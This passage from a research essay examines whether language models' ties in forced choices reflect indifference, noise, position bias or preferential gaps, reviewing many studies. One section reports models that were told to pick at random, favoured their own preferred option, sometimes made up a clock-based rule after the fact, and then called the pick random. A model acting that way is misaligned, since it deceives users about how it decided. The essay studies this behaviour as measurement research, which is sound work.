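|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| A+0.1 over A | 100% | 52.5% | 100% |
| A+0.1 over B | 100% | 48.5% | 50% |
| A+2 over A | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| A+2 over B | 100% | 86% | 50% |
| A−2 over A | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| A−2 over B | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| A+4 over B | 100% | 98% | 100% |

An experimenter who tried only the small improvement would see it break the exact agent's tie, but would struggle to tell the other two agents apart. The noisy agent's 48.5% is so close to the gapped agent's 50% that it would take about 8,700 trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them at the 5% significance level. Comparing A+0.1 with A separates them much more easily, because the gapped agent always takes the improvement, while the noisy agent chooses it only slightly more often than A.

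Improving A by 2 units distinguishes the two agents without this extra comparison. The noisy agent chooses A+2 over A and over B at nearly the same rate, while the gapped agent still chooses between A+2 and B at random. Comparing A and B with a third option, A−2, reveals the same difference. The noisy agent chooses A and B over A−2 at nearly the same rate, while the gapped agent always chooses A over A−2 but chooses B over it only half the time. The gapped agent also produces the forbidden pattern, since it clearly prefers A+2 to A and A to A−2, yet all three are tied with B.

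More trials on the original pair would show that the noisy agent chooses B 54% of the time. The experimenter needs roughly 1,200 independent trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% from 50% at the 5% significance level. If a language model answers the same question 1,200 times, its answers would show only which option it favors under that wording. If rewording the question makes the model favor the other option, the trials need to include many different wordings.

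Deliberation should also help the noisy agent. Suppose it forms 101 independent impressions before each choice and follows the majority. It would choose B about 79% of the time, and the experimenter would need only about 21 choices to detect the lean. But those choices use about 2,100 impressions, so this is no more efficient than counting single answers. Deliberation is more useful if the agent can find new information or correct an error that affects all its impressions.

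More trials or more deliberation would not change the 50% split for the exact and gapped agents. In practice, though, an agent with a gap might form a new preference while deliberating. If it settles on A in some sessions and B in others, that is weak evidence that it was discovering a preference it already had.

The gapped agent's even split is also an assumption, because an agent with no preference doesn't have to choose each option equally often. It might always choose B when its rankings disagree. A forced choice would then hide the gap completely, because the agent would look like an exact agent that values B about 3 units more than A. If its answers vary, it may look confused instead. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options,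 and sometimes reverses the choice, will appear less than fully rational to an AI system learning from those choices.

An agent with a mixture of conflicting orderings would match the gapped agent's choice rates in every row of the table if it had the same two rankings and followed one of them at random on each occasion. It would always have a definite preference, though, so it would have no reason to decline to choose if the format allowed that.

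People who decline to choose often lean one way. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In one group, 60 people had to name a patient in each of 15 cases, and 83% of their votes went to the more popular patient. In another group, 62 people could also flip a coin, which they did 275 times. They gave 581 votes to the more popular patient and 74 to the other. If people chose the coin only when they valued both outcomes equally, splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients should reproduce the 83%, but it gives 77%. To match the first group, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient. Some of these participants may have had a preference but not wanted responsibility for the decision.

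### When unlike things are harder to compare

Someone who attributes the apparent gap to a failure to discriminate can reply that the noise may vary from pair to pair. Comparing two sums of money is easy, while comparing a sum of money with a car requires judging how much the car is worth. Broome's colour example shows that a comparison can be hard even when only one quality matters. A person can tell a reddish-purple patch from a reddish-orange one at a glance and still be unable to say which is redder. Similarly, an agent may distinguish two options perfectly without being able to discriminate between their values.

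This reply works against the forbidden pattern. Suppose the noisy agent's impressions of A and its variants have almost no noise, but its impression of B varies with a standard deviation of 4 units. B is still worth 0.16 more than A on average. Under Thurstone's model, the agent almost always chooses A+2 over A, and A over A−2. But it chooses A−2 over B 29% of the time, A over B 48% of the time, and A+2 over B 68% of the time. An experimenter using a 75% cut-off would record all three as tied with B. The forbidden pattern is therefore evidence against a single threshold, but not against every failure to discriminate.

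The choice rates still differ from the gapped agent's, because they rise steadily as A improves, while the gapped agent's stay at 50% until the improvement exceeds 3 units. About 60 trials of A+2 against B would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 68% choice rate from an even split. Experimenters should therefore look at the rates along a whole chain of improvements, not only at which pairs count as ties.

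A gradual rise in how often an agent chooses A would not prove that B has a definite value, because vagueness could also produce that rise. If it is vague how much each quality of B matters, the agent might use a different precise weighting each time it chooses. As A improves, it would beat B under more of these weightings, so the agent would choose A more often, just as if it were misjudging a fixed value.

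A flat 50% would not prove that there is a gap either. Suppose an agent notices every difference between versions of A, but has a sharp threshold of 3 units whenever it compares one of them with B. If A and B have the same value and the agent guesses when the difference is below the threshold, its choices match the gapped agent's in every row of the table. The two agents differ in whether B has a definite value that the agent fails to detect, and we cannot tell that from these choices.

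Evidence from outside the comparisons might distinguish a failure to discriminate from indifference or a missing preference. Duffy and Smith knew that their participants were failing to discriminate because they had measured the lines. With an AI agent, a researcher might find an internal score for B that predicts the agent's choices in other settings, or that longer deliberation repeatedly narrows the range of ties to the same point. Without such evidence, "it cannot tell" and "it has no preference" may describe the agent's choices equally well.

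The table below summarises the predictions for an agent tied between A and B, assuming that order has no effect and that the agent picks at random when it has no preference.

| Explanation | Small improvement to A | Larger improvements to A | Third options | More trials on A and B | More deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | Breaks the tie | Break the tie | A and B fare exactly alike | Still 50% | Still tied |
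| One fixed threshold | May leave the tie | Two noticeable ones in a row always break it | May show which is better | Still 50% | Breaks the tie only if the threshold shrinks |
| Equal noise in every comparison | Seems to leave the tie | Break it about as soon as they are noticeable against A | A and B fare almost alike | Reveal a lean | Strengthens the lean |
| More noise between unlike things | Seems to leave the tie | Several noticeable ones may leave it, but A's share rises with each | A and B can fare very differently | Reveal a lean | Strengthens the lean if it reduces the noise |
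| Preferential gap | Can leave the tie | Several noticeable ones may leave it, with A's share flat at 50% | A and B can fare very differently | Still 50% | Still tied, unless the agent forms a new preference |

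## Does a forced choice between close options reveal a preference or a habit?

The predictions in the table above assume that presentation order has no effect. Order often does affect language models' choices, and a model that has to answer "A" or "B" may choose between two close options by position alone. This could be how it expresses a tie, but position could also be overriding a preference that the model would otherwise have shown.

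### GPT-4o, the money and the car

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When the amount was $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the "A" answers as a placeholder that the model has learned to use for indifference. The placeholder differs between models. In a sample of five pairs for which each model had no confident preference, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

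Their appendix on this example was a reply to a public objection. A thread on the social network X had shown that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than its preferences did. In the discussion that followed, one reader concluded that the preferences were weak at best. Another replied that order is just one of many influences that the fitted utility model already counts as random variation. The fit does treat order roughly this way, but a model that always answers "A" isn't behaving randomly, because anyone who knows the order can predict its answer.

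The main evidence for the indifference reading is that, across many models, utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. To see why, suppose an experimenter asks about each pair in one order only, and the model answers "A" whenever the options are close. The experimenter will record a firm preference for whichever outcome was listed first, and these records will contradict each other from pair to pair. Averaging over both orders turns them into 50% splits, which no longer conflict.

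But averaging would improve the fit whether the model was exactly indifferent, failed to detect a difference or had a preferential gap. The better fit shows that the "A" answers are weak evidence of which outcome the model prefers, but it doesn't show why. Mazeika and colleagues report no trial at $3,001, which would have tested for exact indifference. The three sums they do report are compatible with both a single point of indifference and a band thousands of dollars wide in which GPT-4o always answers "A".

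The results are also compatible with GPT-4o not being tied between the options. Suppose that label A adds 3 points to the score of whichever option carries it, and that GPT-4o's scores otherwise favour the $3,000 over the car by 0.5 points. At temperature 1, the model will answer "A" 97% of the time when A is the money and 92% of the time when A is the car. Mostly answering "A" in both orders looks like a placeholder for indifference, even though the model's scores favour the money apart from the label bonus. If the money's lead grows well beyond 3 points at $10,000, the model will take the money in both orders, as GPT-4o did.

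### Preferences that order can reverse

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to separate tie-breaking from cases in which order overrides a preference. They asked about each pair equally often in both orders, at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, and calculated how often the model chose each option overall. They then sorted the pairs into three classes:

- The model has a *robust* preference for an option if it chooses that option almost every time at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
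- It has a *fragile* preference if it chooses each option about half the time at temperature 0, because it keeps picking the same position, but chooses one of them more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is *indifferent* if the split is about even at temperature 0 and exactly even at temperature 1.

They illustrate a fragile preference with an option a worth 5, an option b worth 5.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for being listed first. Without noise, whichever option comes first wins. When noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, so the preference that was invisible without noise can be measured.

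Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the better of two paint colours for a child's room or the stronger of two résumés. They sorted the colours and résumés into four tiers of quality and looked for pairs within a tier in which neither option won consistently. For each task, they ran 600 trials at temperature 1 for each of the twelve combinations of model and tier.

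At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for all twelve colour pairs. At temperature 1, Yin and colleagues found a significant preference in eight of the twelve. Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku chose pale linen over oyster 64% of the time. The other six leans were between 54% and 61%. For the résumés, five of the twelve pairs showed a significant preference, the strongest being a 66% to 34% split by Llama 3 8B. (The published p-values for the colours match a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which the résumé results match, would leave seven colour pairs instead of eight.)

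These cases can't be tie-breaking. At temperature 0, Llama 3 8B chose whichever of hot pink and burgundy came second, so it chose burgundy half the time, but it favoured hot pink when sampled above temperature 0. Temperature affects only how the software samples from the scores, so the difference must already have been in the scores at temperature 0. An agent that breaks a tie by position loses nothing, but whenever Llama chose burgundy, it ended up with the option it ranked lower.

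It is less clear that the difference was a preference about children's rooms. The models answered with the name of a colour, so a general tendency to write "hot pink" more readily than "burgundy" could produce the same lean. In the résumé test, the models answered with a candidate's name, but each of the two names appeared equally often on each résumé, so a tendency to pick one name could not favour either résumé. The five résumé pairs are therefore better evidence than the colours that order can override a judgment about the options. Both tests used only one wording of the question, and a different wording might have changed the lean.

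The indifferent class is harder to establish. With 600 trials, an experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a lean of about 56%, but will usually miss a smaller one. A strong position bias also shrinks the measured lean. If a model always picks the second candidate, each résumé wins exactly half the time, however far apart their scores are. Seven combinations showed no significant preference between the résumés. In four of these, the model had picked the same position in at least 99% of trials in the main résumé experiment, so its even split is almost no evidence about whether it valued the résumés equally.

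### What averaging over both orders hides

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much of a preference survives averaging. They studied *LLM judges*, which are language models that compare two answers to the same question. In their model, the log-odds that a judge picks the first answer are

γx + β

where x is the first answer's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its bias towards the first position. Let D be the share of trials in which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the share in which it picks the second. If an experimenter averages the choices over both orders and ignores position, the judge's apparent sensitivity near equal quality is only

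γ(1 − D²)

A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears to have 36% of its real sensitivity. In the hypothetical version of the money-and-car example, D is about 0.91, and apparent sensitivity falls to 18% of the real value. The money wins 52.3% of all trials, but would win 62.2% without the bonus for label A. Ten trials in each order would almost never be enough to distinguish 52.3% from an even split.

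Liu and colleagues tested the formula on real judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on 594 prompts, then its sensitivity on another 198, with and without adjusting for that bias. For the 15 judges where they could make the comparison, the loss of sensitivity closely followed the formula. The estimate for Llama 4 Scout, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 with the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the estimate was zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which picked the first answer in more than 99% of matched trials.

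The comparisons between male and female candidates in "Fragile Preferences" show the same effect. In the second-highest tier, GPT-4o-mini usually picked the second candidate. But it picked the first candidate 40.6% of the time when she was a woman and only 6.2% of the time when he was a man. Averaged over both orders, the woman won 67% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead, which cancels a constant position bias, gives about 76%. (This is a rough figure, because it pools different occupations and names.)

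Averaging choices over both orders cancels the direction of a position bias, but the bias still pushes the results for close pairs towards 50%. An even split can therefore hide a real preference, and utilities fitted to the averaged choices can make close outcomes look closer than they are. Researchers can avoid this by including a position term in the fit, or by averaging log-odds where the model's scores are available.

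### Does order matter more when the options are closer?

If position works like a fixed bonus, it should change the answer only when the difference between the options is small. The best evidence for this comes from multiple-choice tests. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the answers so that each one appeared at every position. It used two separate measures. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes with the order. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the answer letters.

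Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading answers had similar probabilities. In the median case, when we compare a question that flipped with one that did not, the flipped question has the smaller gap between its leading answers about 85% of the time. When answers flipped, they tended to land on letters that the model also favoured on other questions. Preference and habit therefore each explain part of these models' choices. How close the answers are helps determine whether order matters, and a habit of favouring certain letters helps determine which answer the model picks when it does.

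When Ok and colleagues averaged each order with its reverse, the models changed their answers on about a third fewer questions, but this was partly because they settled on the same wrong answer in every order. An answer that stays the same after averaging may therefore not be the one the model would give without bias.

Studies of LLM judges also suggest, with weaker evidence, that the order of options matters more when they are close in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues for the claim that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) tested this on pairs of scientific papers. Judgments were more consistent across orders when the papers' review scores were further apart, but the relationship was weak. The pairs had been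 chosen to differ substantially in quality, so few were close enough to show the effect.

Order effects are also distinct from the randomness of sampling. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) compared a model called JEV with language models on political science tasks. JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when the experimenters repeated 493 comparisons exactly, but swapping the order of the options changed its choice in 8.5% of pairs in one study and 8.8% in another. Repeating each question in only one order would have made many of these choices look much more reliable than they were.

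### Is there one placeholder answer?

On the indifference reading, a model uses a default answer for ties. Position bias varies widely between models, which is compatible with this reading. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its judgment on 25.3% of the pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found less position bias in reasoning models and frontier models than in small ones. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

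Order effects that go in opposite directions can cancel out in such averages. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance. But 24 of the 29 showed significant position bias when tested individually. A judge like this doesn't seem to have a single default position.

Whether a model favours the first or second option can also depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The table shows how often each model, including Claude 4 Sonnet in a later test, chose the first colour at temperature 1.

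| Model | Ideal colours | Fair colours | Plain colours | Harsh colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a reference point learned in training, which would lead them to overrate good options and underrate poor ones. They have not tested this explanation, and it doesn't obviously extend to choices among three options, where GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle one of three plain colours at temperature 0.

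The money and the car are both desirable, so GPT-4o's "A" might reflect this tendency instead of indifference. One way to check is to offer it two equally unwelcome outcomes and see whether it switches to "B". Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects usually go in the same direction across all of a model's low-confidence pairs, which counts against this explanation. However, the distributions they show for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cover only five pairs each.

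More recent models still show order effects, to varying degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases where the order of two text summaries affected a model's judgment of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It favoured the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 cases and a much weaker lean. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects. GPT-5 mini was the main exception, and the direction of its lean depended on the format. Its answers shifted by 15.8 percentage points towards the first option when it restated its view in open text, but by 12.9 points towards the last option in a forced choice.

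In these newer tests, models judge texts rather than state preferences between outcomes. The results show that some recent models still have strong position habits, but not whether those models would treat a choice between $3,000 and a car as GPT-4o did.

### Following the order when one option is clearly worse

A model can also follow the order when the options aren't close. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline one to five years away. Only the $20,000 could arrive by then, so a coherent agent would take it.

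With a deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced this to the order of the options, not uncertainty. The split hardly changed whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000. An extra $400,000 should have swayed an agent that was indifferent between the two offers, and an agent that understood the deadline should have ignored the larger sum. The model may have failed to connect the deadline with the payment date. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the order changed.

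Among 29 other models, only frontier ones such as the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 made the coherent choice 95% to 100% of the time. An even split caused by position is therefore poor evidence that a model values the options similarly. The money-and-car example is stronger evidence, because GPT-4o stopped answering "A" when the sum changed enough.

### Are "random" picks random?

Some models respond to a hard choice by announcing that they will pick at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by adding a random component to the Bradley-Terry model:

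P(x over y) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

With probability α, the model picks one of the two options at random, each equally likely, and otherwise it chooses according to their utilities. If α is 0.4 and the utilities alone would give one option, x, a 90% chance, the model picks x 74% of the time. The formula assumes that the random picks do not depend on the model's preferences.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested that assumption. They first asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In a separate conversation, a user said that a group of friends in Los Angeles could not agree on plans. The user asked the model to choose between two of the activities completely at random, ignoring any preferences. Each model made 10,000 such choices. If the picks were random, an activity's rating would not predict how often the model chose it.

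For GPT-5.5, the correlation between rating and selection rate was 0.82. Access to a clock reduced it to 0.53. The model could have used the clock to choose randomly, for instance by picking the first activity if the last digit was even. But it often looked at the time first and made up the rule afterwards, which let it pick the activity it rated higher. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14, perhaps because heads naturally goes with the first option, which leaves less room to invent a rule.

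Claude Opus 4.7 did the same thing in one example. It rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. It used one rule for reading the clock when that rule selected the mountain, but another when the first would have selected the nightclub. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, even without tools. Models that showed a bias usually presented the choice to the user as random.

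Betley and colleagues considered whether the models were just trying to steer the user towards a better day out. They asked the models to rate how good each activity would be for the user and found that the models' own preferences usually predicted their choices better than these ratings did. For example, the models rarely chose some controversial activities that they rated as good for the user but low in their own preferences. But the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, so this explanation remains possible.

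A model's statement that it is choosing at random is therefore weak evidence of a tie. But the experiment doesn't show that supposedly random picks between close options follow the model's values, because it paired activities at random and many pairs had very different ratings. A high correlation across 100 activities could come mostly from those pairs. Researchers could repeat the test with pairs that the model rates within a point or two of each other, presenting each pair in both orders. If the picks still favoured the higher-rated activity, the model would be acting on a difference it had been told to ignore. If they followed the order instead, the result would be another apparent tie with the same possible explanations as GPT-4o's.

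## What happens when the agent is allowed to say "equal"?

A *neutral option*, such as "equal" or "it depends", lets a model decline to rank two options. Language models often use it heavily, even for pairs they ranked when they had to answer "A" or "B". In such cases either the ranking or the neutral answer is misleading, and finding out which takes further tests.

### What each format does with a tie

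| Format | What a tie turns into | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "A" or "B" | Whether there was a tie at all |
| Scale with a midpoint | The midpoint | Whether the midpoint means equality, doubt or refusal |
| "Equal" and "it depends" as separate answers | One of the two | Any slight lean towards one option |
| A separate score for each option | Two identical scores | Differences smaller than one step of the scale |
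| Open text | A choice, a refusal or a discussion of both sides | Nothing, but someone has to classify the text |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one cannot tell from anonymous forced choices how often respondents had no preference. An even split could come from respondents who all picked at random, or from two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences. Letting respondents abstain measures the ties directly, and asking the same respondent again separates firm preferences from random picks.

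A middle option is also ambiguous. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites survey research in which a middle option improved results on topics where many people are truly neutral, but worsened them on polarising topics. The paper therefore distinguishes a middle option from an option not to answer.

When a judge scores two answers separately, its scores can be too coarse to show a difference that it can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model judged 7,000 pairs of answers. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal although a reference measure ranked one answer higher. When the judge compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an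 accuracy of 78.5%.

### GPT-4o and lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this finding holds when the model can decline to rank the lives.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save one person from one country or one person from another. It answered on a five-point scale, from "strongly prefer" one option to "strongly prefer" the other with "no preference" in the middle, or on a four-point scale without the midpoint. They asked about every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1, which gave 330 answers per scale. GPT-4o answered "no preference" every time on the five-point scale, but its average ratings on the four-point scale formed a hierarchy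 of countries.

Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o values the lives equally when it can say so, and that the question format largely produces its answers. But equal valuation does not explain the hierarchy. If GPT-4o had picked at random whenever it had to choose, every country would have had about the same average. A habit of favouring the first option would have cancelled out, because each pair appeared in both orders. Each average is based on 60 answers, so the smaller steps in the hierarchy may be due to chance, but the larger ones suggest that the names of the countries affected the answers.

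The two results are compatible if GPT-4o leans slightly toward one option but answers "equal" unless the difference is very large. In the Rao-Kupper model, suppose one option leads by half a noise unit and the threshold η is 8. The judge then answers "equal" more than 99.9% of the time, but picks the leading option 62% of the time when "equal" is unavailable. The lean could be a weak preference, or it could be an association that the model picked up from text and that has little to do with how it values lives.

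Khan and colleagues only compared saving one person with saving one other person. An agent that values all lives equally should prefer saving two people to saving one, whatever countries they are from. If GPT-4o answered "no preference" to that question too, its neutral answers could not mean that it values all lives equally.

### Neutral answers in 24 models

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how neutral options affect the agreement between a model's stated and revealed preferences. For stated preferences, they asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. For revealed preferences, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas written for AI systems, where each action served different values. (Wang and colleagues would not count choices in these hypothetical dilemmas as revealed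 preferences.)

In the expanded format, models could also answer that the options were equal, or that it depended or they could not decide. Both of these answers count as neutral. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while variants of one small Mistral model gave neutral answers almost every time. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases.

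Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its abstract answers and once from its choices in the dilemmas. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
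| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models also tended to show higher agreement. The correlation between agreement and a general index of capability was 0.58 across 16 models. When neither format allowed neutral answers, the correlation was −0.2 and not significant.

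### What happens when researchers discard neutral answers

These correlations depend on Mahajan and colleagues' decision to drop every neutral answer and rank the values using only the answers that favoured one side. They cite survey practice and argue that keeping the neutral answers would fill the rankings with ties.

Discarding neutral answers can put values in the wrong order. Each value is compared with 15 others, in both orders and in five wordings, so it appears in 150 abstract questions. Suppose privacy gets a neutral answer in 140 of them and wins eight of the other ten, while truthfulness gets a neutral answer in 50 and wins 70 of the other 100. Without the neutral answers, privacy ranks higher, with a win rate of 80% against 70%. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, truthfulness ranks higher, with 63% against 52%. Davidson's model would also use the neutral answers as evidence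 that two values are close.

The loss of data may explain much of the collapse when both formats allow neutral answers. A model that is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas leaves only 150 for ranking 16 values. That ranking could be mostly noise, in which case it would agree poorly with any other ranking even if the model had real preferences. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case.

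The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is more informative because it happened despite there being fewer answers. If models gave neutral answers regardless of how strong their preferences were, discarding those answers would leave a smaller sample of the same quality, and agreement should not improve. The improvement suggests that neutral answers fall more often on pairs where the forced answer was a poor guide. However, some of the improvement may come from the wording. The forced baseline reproduces an earlier protocol, with questions such as which of two values is more important to uphold. The expanded questions are about which value should take priority in a conflict, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

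Mahajan and colleagues could test this further with the neutral answers they dropped. They could force a model to choose between only those pairs of values it had declined to rank, and see whether its choices predict its behaviour in the dilemmas. If they do, the model had a preference that its neutral answers didn't show.

An answer of "it depends" also need not mean a tie. Someone may firmly favour privacy in medicine and truthfulness in court, and so have no general answer about which comes first. This is a good reason to decline an abstract question but a weaker one when a dilemma supplies the context, so neutral answers to such dilemmas are harder to interpret.

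### A report of a tie or a reluctance to rank?

A model may answer "equal" because it has no preference it can detect, or because training has taught it to stay neutral on sensitive questions, a possibility raised earlier for Claude.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers evidence of this reluctance. A model trained to follow instructions gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts in the study. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, placed almost all of them slightly on the Republican side. Earlier forced-choice studies mostly found that language models lean left, which the paper suggests may come from default answers that happen to match liberal positions. Activations and forced choices can therefore indicate opposite leanings, so neither can simply be taken as the preference behind a neutral answer.

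Respondents also differ in how readily they give a neutral answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on preference lists that contained ties. In a task that allowed the answer "uncertain", Gemini never used it and GPT-5.2 used it 63% of the time. The human annotators who compared images in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) declared between 0% and 25.7% of pairs tied, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking.

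We can separate the two readings by checking whether neutral answers become more common as the options get closer. They do in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for the most closely matched pairs. An experimenter could run the same check on GPT-4o by varying the number of lives on each side. If "no preference" means a tie, it should be common near a single balance point and rare far from it. If it comes from a reluctance to rank people by nationality, it should persist when one side has many more lives and disappear when the question doesn't mention countries.

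Passing this check would not fully rule out reluctance, because a cautious judge also declares more ties when the options are close. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers with known differences. In one set, both answers were correct, but one left out a step in its evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The incomplete answer had citations, which tend to impress judges, so Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore them.

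The stricter instructions stopped the judges from picking answers for their citations. They also made the judges call many of these pairs ties, although the judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was wrong. So the ties did depend on the size of the gap. But when Zhao and colleagues had the judge first strip the citations from both answers and then compare them, it picked the more complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases. The judges could detect the difference, and the instructions had changed how large it had to be before they would declare a winner. (The stripped versions also keep a record of missing evidence, which may make the difference easier to spot.)

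Experimenters therefore need to measure, on the same pairs, both whether the agent can tell the options apart and whether it calls them equal, as the line-length experiment did with people. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) uses a similar design for audio. Listeners judge whether they can tell two processed recordings apart and say which they prefer, if either. If people who can hear the difference still have no preference, their tie isn't caused by an inability to hear it. A language model can nearly always tell two texts apart, so the equivalent test has to measure whether it can detect a difference in their value. After the model answers "equal", the experimenter can force it to choose many times, in both orders and in many wordings, and check whether it consistently favors one option.

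### Simulated users with no preference

Even if a model consistently leans towards one option, that does not prove it was hiding a preference. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models make choices for imaginary users with specified preferences. One prompt described the user's attitude to risk and stated that the user had no preference about colour saturation. The model then chose between a bright orange phone case and a muted grey one.

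Ren and colleagues tested whether changing the user's attitude to risk changed the choice of colour. They did not require an even split between the colours. In five open-weight models, changing the attitude to risk shifted the probability of a choice by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 simulated situations. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference about colour, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6%.

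The models could nevertheless report that the user was neutral. In 515 of 800 tests on another set of questions, a model reported this with at least 90% accuracy, but its choices still shifted by more than 15 points. The shift arose mainly when the model compared the options. Blocking its attention to the description of the user's risk attitude at that stage reduced the shift by 72% to 88%.

Offering an explicit "indifferent" answer did not reliably correct the shift, which remained large in some tests. In one model, OLMo-2-32B, the user's attitude to risk also had only 13% to 29% of its usual influence on the choices it was supposed to affect. The model may have been answering "indifferent" even where the user had a preference.

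This experiment tests whether models can act out indifference specified by someone else, which may differ from indifference of their own. But it shows that a model can accurately report being neutral and still favor one option for irrelevant reasons when forced to choose. GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries could arise in a similar way. To test this, an experimenter could vary details of the prompt that should not matter, such as the persona or the setting, and see whether the hierarchy changes.

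### Forced labels on tied training data

Ties also matter in training, because many language models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, marks the better answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a widely used method, training then makes the marked answer more likely relative to the other. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

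L = −log σ(μ)

μ = β [ log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ]

Here π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. The function σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^−μ) is the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier, with μ as the gap in value. Training lowers the loss by raising μ.

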